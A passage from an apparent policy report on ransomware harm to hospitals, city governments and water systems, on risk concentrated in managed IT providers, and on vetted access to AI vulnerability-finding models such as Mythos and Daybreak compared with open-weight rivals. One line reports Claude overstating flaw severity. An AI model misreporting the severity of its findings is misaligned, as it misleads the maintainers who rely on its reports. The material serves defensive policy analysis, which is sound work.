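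The evidence that the attacks caused the higher death rates is fairly strong. Attackers tended to hit larger and less rural hospitals, but nothing the researchers measured predicted when an attack would come, and death rates had not been rising beforehand. Patients who were already admitted when an attack began could not have chosen the hospital because of it. Death rates also rose more in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care.

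The size of the effect is less certain. In the earlier version, the main comparison gave a rise of only 21%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A comparison with hospitals that were attacked later gave 36%. Neither comparison showed a similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died in hospital might have died soon after leaving even without an attack, or the 30-day measure may have been too noisy to detect a few dozen deaths.

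Other studies have found no effect on deaths. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* examined the attack's spread through British hospitals in 2017. Affected hospitals cancelled 50% more outpatient appointments than others, but deaths in their emergency departments did not rise. Emergency department deaths are only a small part of all hospital deaths, though, and the attack lasted less than a day. Another study in the review by Straw and colleagues found no difference in a hospital's death rates from year to year, but a yearly average could easily hide a few weeks of higher death rates.

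If AI increases the number of attacks, the number of deaths should rise with it. The FBI received 460 reports of ransomware in health care in 2025, up from 238 in 2024 (Dilworth, 2026, *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*). About a fifth of the health care attacks in the earlier database involved hospitals. If that share still held, and each hospital attack still led to about one death, there would have been around 90 extra deaths among Medicare patients in 2025. This is a very rough guess, because the FBI's reports and the database count different things, and hospitals may have become better at coping since 2021.

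### The hospitals next door

An attack on one hospital also affects those around it. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a four-hospital system in San Diego County for a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that were working normally.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | During the attack | Four weeks after |
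|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Visits stayed high after the attacked hospitals recovered, which suggests that the departments were getting busier anyway. The jump in ambulance arrivals is easier to attribute to the attack because it mostly disappeared afterwards. Stroke patients at the two departments waited no longer for a brain scan than before the attack.

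Cardiac arrest patients did worse during the attack. Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied the same two hospitals over the same weeks. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, four of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack, one of 22 during it, and five of 12 afterwards. The drop from 40% to under 5% is alarming and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is based on few patients. The study also lacked full data on how long ambulances took and whether bystanders had tried resuscitation, both of which strongly affect survival.

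The larger Medicare study found no increase in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Both results can be true, since a full ward may still treat most patients safely even if a few extra minutes in an ambulance are fatal for someone in cardiac arrest. So far, there is good evidence that attacks crowd neighbouring hospitals but only weak evidence that they cause deaths there.

### A death in London

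In June 2024, a ransomware attack locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and doctors' surgeries in London. Doctors had to wait for blood results they needed for operations and transfusions, even though the hospitals' own systems were not the target. One supplier's failure can affect many providers at once, as US hospitals had found earlier that year when attackers hit the payments company Change Healthcare.

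The Independent's *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’* (2025) reports that two hospital trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments after a cyber attack. Digital Watch's *NHS patient death linked to cyber attack delays* reports that more than 1,000 operations were also postponed and 1,100 cancer treatments delayed. The disruption lasted for months.

A year after the attack, HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, revealed that the attack had contributed to a patient's death. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital's trust reviewed the care of a patient who died unexpectedly during the disruption and found several contributing factors, including a delayed blood test. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first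 case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

This was probably not the first such death. The Medicare study suggests there were dozens of earlier ones, but a statistical estimate cannot identify which patients would have lived. A review of one patient's care can identify a particular delay, though the trust did not conclude that a prompt result would have saved the patient. Straw and colleagues cite 170 reported cases of patient harm from the Synnovis attack.

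### Mississippi, and why distance matters

On 19 February 2026, ransomware shut down the network of the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC). The centre is large, but much of a rural state depends on it. According to TechTarget's *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack* (2026), it runs more than 30 clinics and Mississippi's only Level 1 trauma centre, the highest grade of unit for severe injuries.

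For nine days, staff worked without phone lines or Wi-Fi and used paper charts, some for the first time in their careers. The centre cancelled appointments and elective surgery. Its emergency department turned ambulances away at first, but UMMC's *Cyberattack Update*, a memo to staff, reported that it was accepting them again while the network was still down. By then surgeons were doing emergency operations, and staff were contacting chemotherapy patients to arrange appointments.

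UMMC's February revenue was $34.2 million below the expected $194.1 million, a shortfall of about 18%, according to Our Tupelo's *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack*. Managers expected to recover some of it by billing for care recorded on paper and rescheduling operations. Officials later confirmed that nobody had paid a ransom (Dilworth, 2026, *No ransoms paid in cyberattacks on UMMC and IHL, officials say*).

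Hospitals can take days or weeks to restore their systems after a cyberattack. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for 28 days in 2020, at a cost of about $65 million. In August 2026, the AnMed health system still had ten facilities closed a week after an attack, according to Hughes (2026) in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*. The University of New Mexico's hospitals recovered faster in October. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) described cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that two days after the diversions, the university said everything was working again and that it had paid no ransom.

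Small hospitals have the same problems with fewer staff to handle them. In October 2026, an attack on the hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, forced it to send critical patients elsewhere and replace its computers and network. Its emergency room stayed open, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). A month earlier, a rural Missouri hospital had trouble with its records, sending scans and directing emergency patients. A gang claimed responsibility, but DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) reports that the hospital had not confirmed a ransomware attack.

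Diverting patients is much riskier when the next hospital is far away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones, in both distance and travel time. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health puts the median journey at over 30 minutes for rural patients and under 10 for urban ones. In the most remote places the trip can take an hour, and a county with two ambulances has only one available until the other returns.

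*Understanding the Rise of Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals*, by Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, reports that emergency visits fell by 10% at rural hospitals in the first week of an attack, compared with 19% at urban ones. One likely reason is that rural patients had nowhere else to go, so they received care from a hospital working without its systems. About a third of attacks on rural hospitals led to ambulance diversion. The study covered only 43 rural hospitals and measured visits and revenue rather than deaths. It is reasonable to infer that distance from other hospitals puts rural patients in more danger during an attack, but nobody has yet measured that danger.

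McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital also loses between 0.5% and 1% of its annual revenue, before paying for investigators or lawyers. This loss hurts because most hospitals' profit margins are in the low single digits.

### When a city loses its systems

In late July 2025, staff in St. Paul, Minnesota, a city of about 300,000 people, noticed suspicious activity on the city's network. The city shut down its information systems to contain the attack. Residents could not pay water bills online, and libraries and other public buildings lost their Wi-Fi. Mayor Melvin Carter declared a local emergency, and the governor called in cyber specialists from the Minnesota National Guard because the attack was more than the city and its contractors could handle.

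People could still call 911 after the cyberattack on St. Paul. It probably helped that Ramsey County, not the city, runs the dispatch centre. About two weeks after the attack, some 3,500 city employees began going to a downtown auditorium to have their passwords reset. The city refused to pay, and a ransomware gang published 43 gigabytes of its files. Officials did not report that AI played any role.

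St. Paul had an IT department, outside contractors and help from the National Guard, and it still took weeks to restore services after its cyberattack. A village has no specialists of its own, and the Guard could not help every village if AI made such attacks much more common.

In May 2023, ransomware disabled the software that passes emergency calls to police and firefighters in Dallas, so call takers wrote down the details by hand and dispatchers read them out over the radio. The municipal court closed for weeks. The city council later approved about $8.5 million for the response, or roughly $6.50 per resident.

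In 2019, Baltimore officials refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000 after an attack on the city's systems. They put the total cost of the attack at around $18 million, including lost and delayed income, or about $30 per resident. House sales stalled because the city could not confirm whether sellers owed it money. Paying the ransom would not have avoided all of these losses, because a city that pays still has to investigate the attack and rebuild its systems, and the criminals' decryption key may not work.

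For poor residents, the most serious loss can be benefit payments, because a family whose housing benefit stops may fall behind on rent. An attack on the London borough of Hackney in October 2020 disrupted housing benefit and other services, and some did not return to normal until 2022. Nobody appears to have studied such effects, or the effect of slower emergency dispatch on deaths, nearly as carefully as the Medicare study examined hospital attacks.

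### Who can work by hand?

Hospitals, cities and water systems can all do some of their work without computers, but they differ in how much they can do and how soon delays become dangerous.

| | What staff can do by hand | What is hard to replace | When delay becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Examine patients, write orders, perform some emergency surgery | Scans, radiotherapy, fast test results, medical histories | Minutes for a cardiac arrest or stroke |
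| City government | Dispatch by radio, take payments in person | Court files, benefit records, property records | Minutes for dispatch, days or weeks for most other services |
| Water system | Run pumps and valves on site | Remote monitoring of distant sites | Often hours, depending on the water in storage |

Water systems have the simplest fallback, as Braham's quick return to manual control showed. Running a pump takes far less information than treating a patient, and a full water tower gives the operator time. Hospitals have the most trouble working without their systems, because doctors cannot take scans by hand or remember thousands of medical histories. Most city services can wait, but the backlog grows every day and someone has to enter the paper records later.

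Working without computers takes more people, and small organisations have few to spare. A city can send extra staff to its pumping stations, but a village with one operator cannot watch three sites at once. Manual work also takes skills that newer staff may not have. Straw and colleagues describe junior doctors, trained entirely on digital systems, struggling with paper. The same could happen at a water plant as older operators retire, unless their replacements practise running it by hand.

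Staff also have to notice that the computers have failed before they can switch to manual procedures. A blank screen is obvious, but they may trust a false reading on a tank gauge or a wrong dose in a patient's record and carry on as normal until someone is hurt.

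## Do shared IT providers protect small organisations or multiply their risk?

Many small organisations have nobody on staff who can spot an intruder or rebuild a server, so they pay a managed service provider, a company that runs IT or security for many organisations. The provider typically installs updates, manages the firewall, makes backups and helps staff with computer problems. A good provider makes each client harder to attack, but an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to reach all of its clients.

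The main attraction of a shared provider is cost. A town of 1,000 people that hires its own $120,000 specialist spends $120 per resident. If 200 such towns share one specialist through a provider, the cost falls to 60 cents per resident plus the provider's profit, though each town gets only about nine hours of the specialist's time a year. Towns may have little choice. In ITPro's *Hacked Texas government agencies face $2.5 million ransom*, Gary Heinrich, mayor of Keene, Texas, said many use providers "because we don't have a staff big enough to have IT in house".

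Providers need extensive access to their clients' computers to do this work. A technician can't install an update without permission to change the computer's software, or back up files without being able to read them. The provider also needs a remote connection to avoid driving to each client. A joint advisory by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its British, Canadian and US counterparts confirms that providers usually need both a trusted connection to the client's network and privileged access to its systems. In ProPublica's *The new target that enables ransomware hackers to paralyze dozens of towns*, Kyle Hanslovan, who runs the security company Huntress, says that software built to send updates to every client quickly can send ransomware just as fast.

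Other outside companies, such as the London laboratory company Synnovis, supply a single service from their own computers. Billing and emergency alerts are often supplied this way. When such a supplier fails, its clients' computers usually still work, but the clients can do little except wait or find a substitute. The service can return for everyone once the supplier fixes its own systems, whereas after an attack through a managed service provider, somebody may have to repair each client's machines separately.

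### Attacks that spread through a provider

On 16 August 2019, ransomware hit 23 local governments in Texas, all clients of one provider. According to *What States, Locals, and the Business Community Should Know and Do* (Crawford, 2020), testimony by the head of the state's IT agency, the agency learned at 8:36 a.m. that eight had been affected and received eleven more reports over the next two hours. At about 10:30 it heard that one municipality had lost the system that monitored and distributed its entire water supply. The governor declared a disaster shortly after 11.

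The attackers demanded $2.5 million, which nobody paid. The state's response cost about a tenth of that amount, roughly $11,000 per local government, not counting what the victims spent on rebuilding. State support ended within a week. MeriTalk's *Beating back an international ransomware attack Texas style* quotes a state official saying that many of the victims "didn't really have an IT shop", so responders had to go to them in person. One team travelled for more than ten hours. Crawford testified that responders had visited every site by 18 August, while the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (2020) gives 20 August.

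The quick recovery took the state's military department, its emergency managers, a university security team, federal agencies and private contractors, all following a plan that Texas had spent two years preparing. Crawford doubted that the local governments could have recovered alone without paying the ransom or spending a lot of time and money. She also counted 57 ransomware events at Texas governments and public bodies in 2019. If she counted each victim separately, as her monthly figures suggest, the attack through one provider accounted for 40% of the year's known cases.

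Route Fifty's *Texas Chief Information Officer Shares Lessons Learned from Ransomware Attack* (2019) reports that the state's chief information officer partly blamed the 23 victims, saying they had neglected basic precautions while other government bodies were protected. ProPublica found that the provider served more than 300 law enforcement agencies and that it was unclear why the attack had reached only some of its clients. If the officer was right, a client's own precautions can limit the damage even when an attack comes through a trusted provider.

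In July 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Kaseya's software, which managed service providers use to control their clients' computers. The flaw was in the version that customers ran on their own servers, according to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Kaseya (2021) reported that the attackers breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers, and through them 800 to 1,500 small organisations. That is an average of 16 to 30 small organisations for each breached customer.

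Kaseya stressed that the affected organisations were a tiny part of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 that its customers looked after. It had an interest in reporting a low count, and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it was too early to know the true effect because the attack came just before a holiday weekend. The attack affected businesses in at least 17 countries and closed most of a Swedish chain's 800 supermarkets.

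The victims also included two small Maryland towns. Neither Leonardtown, with about 2,900 residents, nor North Beach, with about 2,000, had IT staff or dealt directly with Kaseya, according to StateScoop's *Maryland towns impacted in Kaseya ransomware breach*. Neither could therefore have checked the company's security. Leonardtown had to delay its quarterly utility bills. North Beach's water and phone systems kept working, and Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Second SoMD town hit in ransomware attack* (2021) reported that staff used files stored online until they got their computers back ten days later.

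### Failures of a shared service

Change Healthcare handles 15 billion health care transactions a year, including insurance claims and pharmacy payments, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024). Ransomware disabled much of the company in February 2024. When the association surveyed about 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported a financial effect and 74% an effect on patient care. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. These shares could be too high, because the association represents hospitals and badly affected ones may have been more likely to reply. Even so, one company's failure clearly cut off money to a large part of US health care.

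In Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 67% of respondents said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another claims processor. The American Hospital Association later reported that the hack's effects on a hospital depended partly on its cash reserves and whether it had other suppliers. A rural hospital that barely breaks even is likely to have little cash and few alternative suppliers.

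TechRepublic's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Affects Over 100 Million People* reports that the head of UnitedHealth, Change's parent company, told the Senate that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. The final number of people affected was about 192.7 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

In November 2025, ransomware disabled CodeRED, a service that towns and counties across the United States used to send emergency alerts to residents' phones. Its owner, Crisis24, abandoned the damaged system and moved customers to a new one, using a backup from 31 March. People who had signed up after that date could be missing from the new system. Local officials had to rely on other channels, such as social media and the federal alert system. An outage like this could lead to deaths if it happened during a wildfire.

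The most recent case on this scale did less harm, and its cause is less certain. On 10 October 2026, online payments failed at utilities that use billing software from CUSI, an Arkansas company. *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* (Topping, 2026) lists six affected utilities in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado. Customers paid by cash or cheque, and three of the utilities had full service back within about five days. One Texas utility blamed a security incident at its payment processor without naming the company. As of 19 October, CUSI had not explained the cause, and nobody had established that it was ransomware.

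In February, a confirmed ransomware attack on another payment company, BridgePay, had stopped customers of several water utilities from paying their bills. One jurisdiction in Wichita, Kansas, restored payments while BridgePay was still down, because another of the jurisdiction's suppliers found a workaround, according to WaterISAC's *Ransomware Attack at Payment Platform Provider BridgePay Causes Disruptions at Water Utilities*.

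Police and emergency dispatchers also share suppliers. In November, DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) described agencies using backup procedures after a shared dispatch system went offline, though emergency calls still got through.

### Four towns a year, or 200 at once

A shared IT provider can reduce the number of attacks and still increase the total harm. In an invented example, 200 towns each run their own IT and each face a 2% chance of a breach every year. About four towns are breached in an average year. If the breaches are independent, more than ten are breached in only about one year in 400.

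Now suppose one provider runs IT for all 200 towns and has a 1% chance of being breached each year. The average falls to two towns hit a year, but a breach would hit all 200 at once, about once every 100 years.

Losing 200 towns' systems at once is much worse than losing them one at a time, because a limited number of people can repair them. Suppose responders can restore ten towns a week. Four towns hit at different times of the year would each have their systems back within a week, but if all 200 were hit together, the last would wait 20 weeks. The table measures harm in town-weeks, each equal to one town going without its systems for one week. The last column shows the harm if barriers between clients stop the attack after 20 towns.

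| | Each town runs its own IT | One provider, no barriers | One provider, barriers between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach | 2% per town | 1% for the provider | 1% for the provider |
| Towns hit in one breach | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Average number of towns hit per year | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Longest wait for repair | Usually 1 week | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Average town-weeks lost per year | 4 | 21 | 0.3 |

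Without barriers, the provider halves the number of towns hit but multiplies the average time lost by five. It would have to cut its own risk from 1% to about 0.2% to do as well as the separate towns. With barriers, it does far better than the separate towns even at a 1% risk.

Faster repair would help, but not enough. If responders could restore 23 towns a week, as Texas did, the unprotected provider would still cause nearly ten town-weeks of disruption a year. Texas also needed much of the state's emergency apparatus to restore those 23 towns.

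Spare equipment could also run short if all 200 towns needed new computers in the same week. A town would normally borrow staff or machines from its neighbours, but the neighbours would need help too.

The example is simpler than reality. A town that hires a provider can still be attacked directly, for instance through staff who open malicious emails. Attacks on providers don't always reach every customer, as Texas and Kaseya both show. The repair queue matters much less for a shared service like billing, where one company does most of the work. The scarce resources there are cash and substitute suppliers.

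### What cheaper intrusion changes

Attackers get more victims from a provider for the same effort. Hanslovan told ProPublica that one intrusion can give an attacker hundreds or thousands of extra computers, and that the attacker usually negotiates with the provider instead of each client. Small organisations are protected from direct attack partly because pursuing each one for payment takes human time, which attackers save by negotiating with the provider. In one 2019 case, the ransom for a New York provider's 200 clients came to about $2 million, or $10,000 each. Few gangs would spend as long negotiating for $10,000 as for $2 million.

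For the same reason, large providers were already worth a skilled criminal's time. Lower attack costs hardly matter to someone expecting $2 million, but they could make a village worth attacking for the first time, so they may raise a small town's direct risk faster than a large provider's. If the towns' risk in the example doubled to 4% and the provider's stayed at 1%, hiring the provider would look better than before, though without barriers it would still lead to more lost town-weeks.

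Small providers are in a worse position. A firm with ten clients may once have been too small to attract a skilled intruder, and it may have no more security staff than the towns it serves. Specialised suppliers could also lose some of the protection that obscurity gave them. Carlini and colleagues argued that AI makes less common software worth attacking, and billing software for rural water utilities fits that description.

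No public evidence shows that attackers used AI in the Texas, Kaseya, Change Healthcare, CodeRED or CUSI cases. The Texas and Kaseya attacks came before AI models could have helped much. The closest known example is the campaign GuidePoint described, which used hundreds of AI agents. Its victims had only a piece of software in common, and GuidePoint does not say that the attacker reached them through a provider's access.

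AI also gives organisations a stronger reason to pay for good monitoring. The models in AISI's tests succeeded on networks that nobody was defending, and a town with one clerk can't watch its network at night. A provider with 200 clients can afford staff to do this, but it is much less clear whether a typical small provider employs them.

### How well do small providers protect themselves?

The available evidence on small providers is discouraging but old. ProPublica reported in 2019 that attackers had got in through weak passwords, a lack of two-factor authentication and uninstalled updates. The security company Huntress alone had worked with about three dozen providers hit by ransomware that year. An attack on one Wisconsin company cut 400 dental practices off from their electronic files.

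Clients of a very small provider can lose their IT support just after an attack. A married couple in Oregon ran PM Consultants from their home and managed updates, firewalls and backups for dozens of dental clinics. After ransomware spread to the clinics in July 2019, they were all waiting for the same firm to restore their computers, and their calls went to voicemail. A week later the firm told them to find help elsewhere, and less than three weeks after the attack it announced that it was closing. It said its team was too small to restore so many computers.

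Chris Loehr, whose company helps victims negotiate ransoms, told ProPublica that almost anyone can start a provider because it takes little money or experience. But Loehr and Hanslovan both sell security services, and they mostly see providers after something has gone wrong. Their cases show that some small providers were badly protected, but not what share were. No recent survey appears to measure this, so it is unclear whether a typical provider is twice as safe as its clients, as the example assumes, or no safer.

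Size doesn't guarantee good security either. UnitedHealth is one of the largest companies in the world, yet its chief executive testified that attackers had entered its subsidiary Change Healthcare through a remote login that didn't require multi-factor authentication.

### Who pays when a provider fails?

Contracts often leave unclear who must pay when a provider is attacked. Loehr described a provider that paid the ransom only for clients who had bought its backup service, which had failed. The others had to decide for themselves whether to pay. The owner of the New York provider feared that a court might treat payment as an admission of fault, so the owner refused to pay for any of the 200 clients and left them to bear the cost.

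Suing a small provider may recover very little, even under a liability clause, because the provider can pay only from its assets and insurance. As it dissolved, PM Consultants told clients they could submit a claim, but a firm run from a couple's home is unlikely to have enough to compensate dozens of clinics. Large suppliers can pay, but court cases are slow. HIPAA Journal reports that a court has allowed Nebraska's lawsuit over the Change Healthcare breach to proceed.

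Some duties stay with the client whatever the contract says. US hospitals remain responsible for making sure patients learn that their data has been stolen, even if it was stolen from a supplier. The US health department's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity incident frequently asked questions* explains that a hospital may delegate sending the notices. Other laws apply to providers themselves, but a contract can settle practical questions without waiting for a legislature.

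The joint advisory recommends that contracts state whether the client or the provider is responsible for securing systems, detecting intruders and responding to them. Contracts should also state which services are excluded and when the provider must report an incident. If a client has paid only for updates but assumes its provider is also watching for intruders, nobody may be watching. One of PM's competitors, Dentech, makes clients who refuse its recommended precautions sign a waiver. The waiver protects Dentech, but clients also learn from it exactly what risk they are taking.

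States have more power to demand better terms than a village with one small contract, which has little. Before the 2019 attack, Texas negotiated an emergency response contract that any local government in the state could use, with guaranteed response times and no retainer fee.

### Limiting the damage

The advisory's main technical recommendation is to give the provider no more access than the job requires. A company that looks after the billing computers doesn't need control of the pumps. The client should require a second login check on every provider account, review what those accounts do, and disable them when the contract ends. With tighter access, the provider may have to ask permission or send someone in person for work it used to do remotely. Dentech accepts some of that inconvenience by limiting even its own staff's access to remote-management software and often installing updates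 on site.

The provider is mostly responsible for keeping its clients separate. It should keep each client's data apart and never use the same administrator password for more than one client. In the example, barriers that cut the number of victims tenfold cut the time lost seventyfold, because the remaining victims also wait less time for repair. Clients benefit even if the provider is no better at keeping attackers out. But a small client can't see how its provider treats the others, so it has to rely on the contract or an outside audit.

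Backups still protect clients when the provider's defences and barriers both fail, as long as the attacker can't reach them. Huntress dealt with one provider whose clients lost their backups along with their computers, and concluded that paying the ransom was the only way to recover the files. Kaufman, one of the Texas cities, had improved its backups through a different company after an earlier attack, and its computers were down for only 24 hours in August 2019. But its police department, which used other software, lost months of dashcam video.

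A backup also has to be recent and complete, and the only reliable way to check is to restore from it before an emergency. CodeRED's customers learned how old their supplier's backup was only when they needed it. A county that keeps its own current list of residents' phone numbers can load it into a replacement service, and a utility that keeps its own billing records will still know what each customer owes while it collects payments by cheque.

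## How much time do limits on access to AI models buy?

Some AI developers have given defenders access to their most capable models before releasing them to the public, so that software makers can find and repair flaws while attackers still have weaker models. AISI calls this interval a preparation time. It ends when a comparable model becomes available without the same safeguards, which took about seven months in 2026. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but many small operators update their equipment too slowly to benefit fully.

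### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead offered it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

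Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Companies that own the code can fix it quickly. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs came more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

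| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

It was still early, since the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, though that average leaves out those not yet patched.

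Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted again when the programme was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings of any severity, about a tenth had reached maintainers, and Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, still under 2%. Claude also tended to overstate severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already criticised the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

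These percentages probably understate what the programme achieved, because the ledger seems to omit flaws that partners fixed in their own products. But they do show that finding flaws is now faster than checking, reporting and repairing them, which people still have to do.

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for only two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which has similar abilities but passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Glasswing members received the same model with those safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

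Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including defenders. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An organisation that relied on Mythos 5 lost almost three weeks of its head start.

### Were small operators included?

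The launch partners named in April included no utility, hospital or maker of industrial controllers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, noted that the programme appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose equipment runs plants around the world. Anthropic did not name the 40 or so other organisations in the programme, so an equipment maker could have been among them.

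In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, this time including some in power, water, health care and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, an attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. By comparison, all the US water systems serving 10,000 people or fewer together supply only around 50 million. Many of the new partners were suppliers whose software other organisations use, so small operators could benefit indirectly, but Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether any of these suppliers make controllers.

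Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A village utility lacks the influence to do that, and lack of influence is one of the four shortages Nather described.

Access later widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. In October the company opened three levels of vetted access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) recommends the lowest level for most critical infrastructure operators and sets a target of answering applications within two days. Applicants must have a paid plan, pass an identity check, use two-factor authentication on their accounts and describe their security work. A utility whose only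 employee runs the pumps may have no security work to describe.

Such a utility could probably benefit from the model more easily through a managed service provider. A provider can apply to use the model on its clients' behalf, as long as its own staff review the results and clients never operate the model themselves. Direct access would be less useful because much of the programme is about finding flaws in source code, and a small utility usually has neither the right nor the ability to change the software it buys.

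### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI also vets defenders, and it has made more direct offers to local services. It began with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and $10 million in credits for teams that had already fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. On 30 April it promised to extend the programme to every level of government, including local infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

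OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has one level for ordinary defensive work, which uses its main models, and another for more sensitive work, which uses specialised models. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI is also committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electricity operators and state and local governments, and wants recipients to use this support within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* notes that the money is credit against OpenAI's own products, so a town cannot spend it on a new controller.

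After the July attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It reports that teams used this support to check programs and settings and to develop fixes while the water kept running, but it does not say how many utilities were involved. Another pilot trains an initial group of public-sector and water defenders through MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares security help among state and local bodies.

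A week after the $1 billion announcement, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body, including local and tribal ones, for the first level at half price. That offer doesn't cover the many small water systems that are privately owned. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical equipment.

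### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Vetting stops working once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because the open-weight model's developer cannot monitor users or recall copies. AISI measures the lag between closed and open-weight models by matching each open-weight model to the earliest closed model with similar results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but AISI trusts this comparison less because it uses fewer tests. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

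Two newer measurements suggest that the lag has stopped shrinking, at least for now. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag using an index from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the lag had "broadly held".

| Measurement | Leading open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
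| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The last figure is the time from June, when Mythos 5 was released, to November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (the files needed to run the model). The two models performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones, though neither finished the hardest range.

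Even if the lag stays the same, the free models available to attackers keep improving. Mythos Preview's abilities were limited to a restricted programme in April, but the public could download a model with similar abilities in November. IAPS had predicted in the spring that Chinese models would reach that level by November or sooner. Anthropic had expected many rivals to reach it within 6 to 12 months of June, and the first open-weight model did so in five months.

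### Moonshot's attempt to hold back

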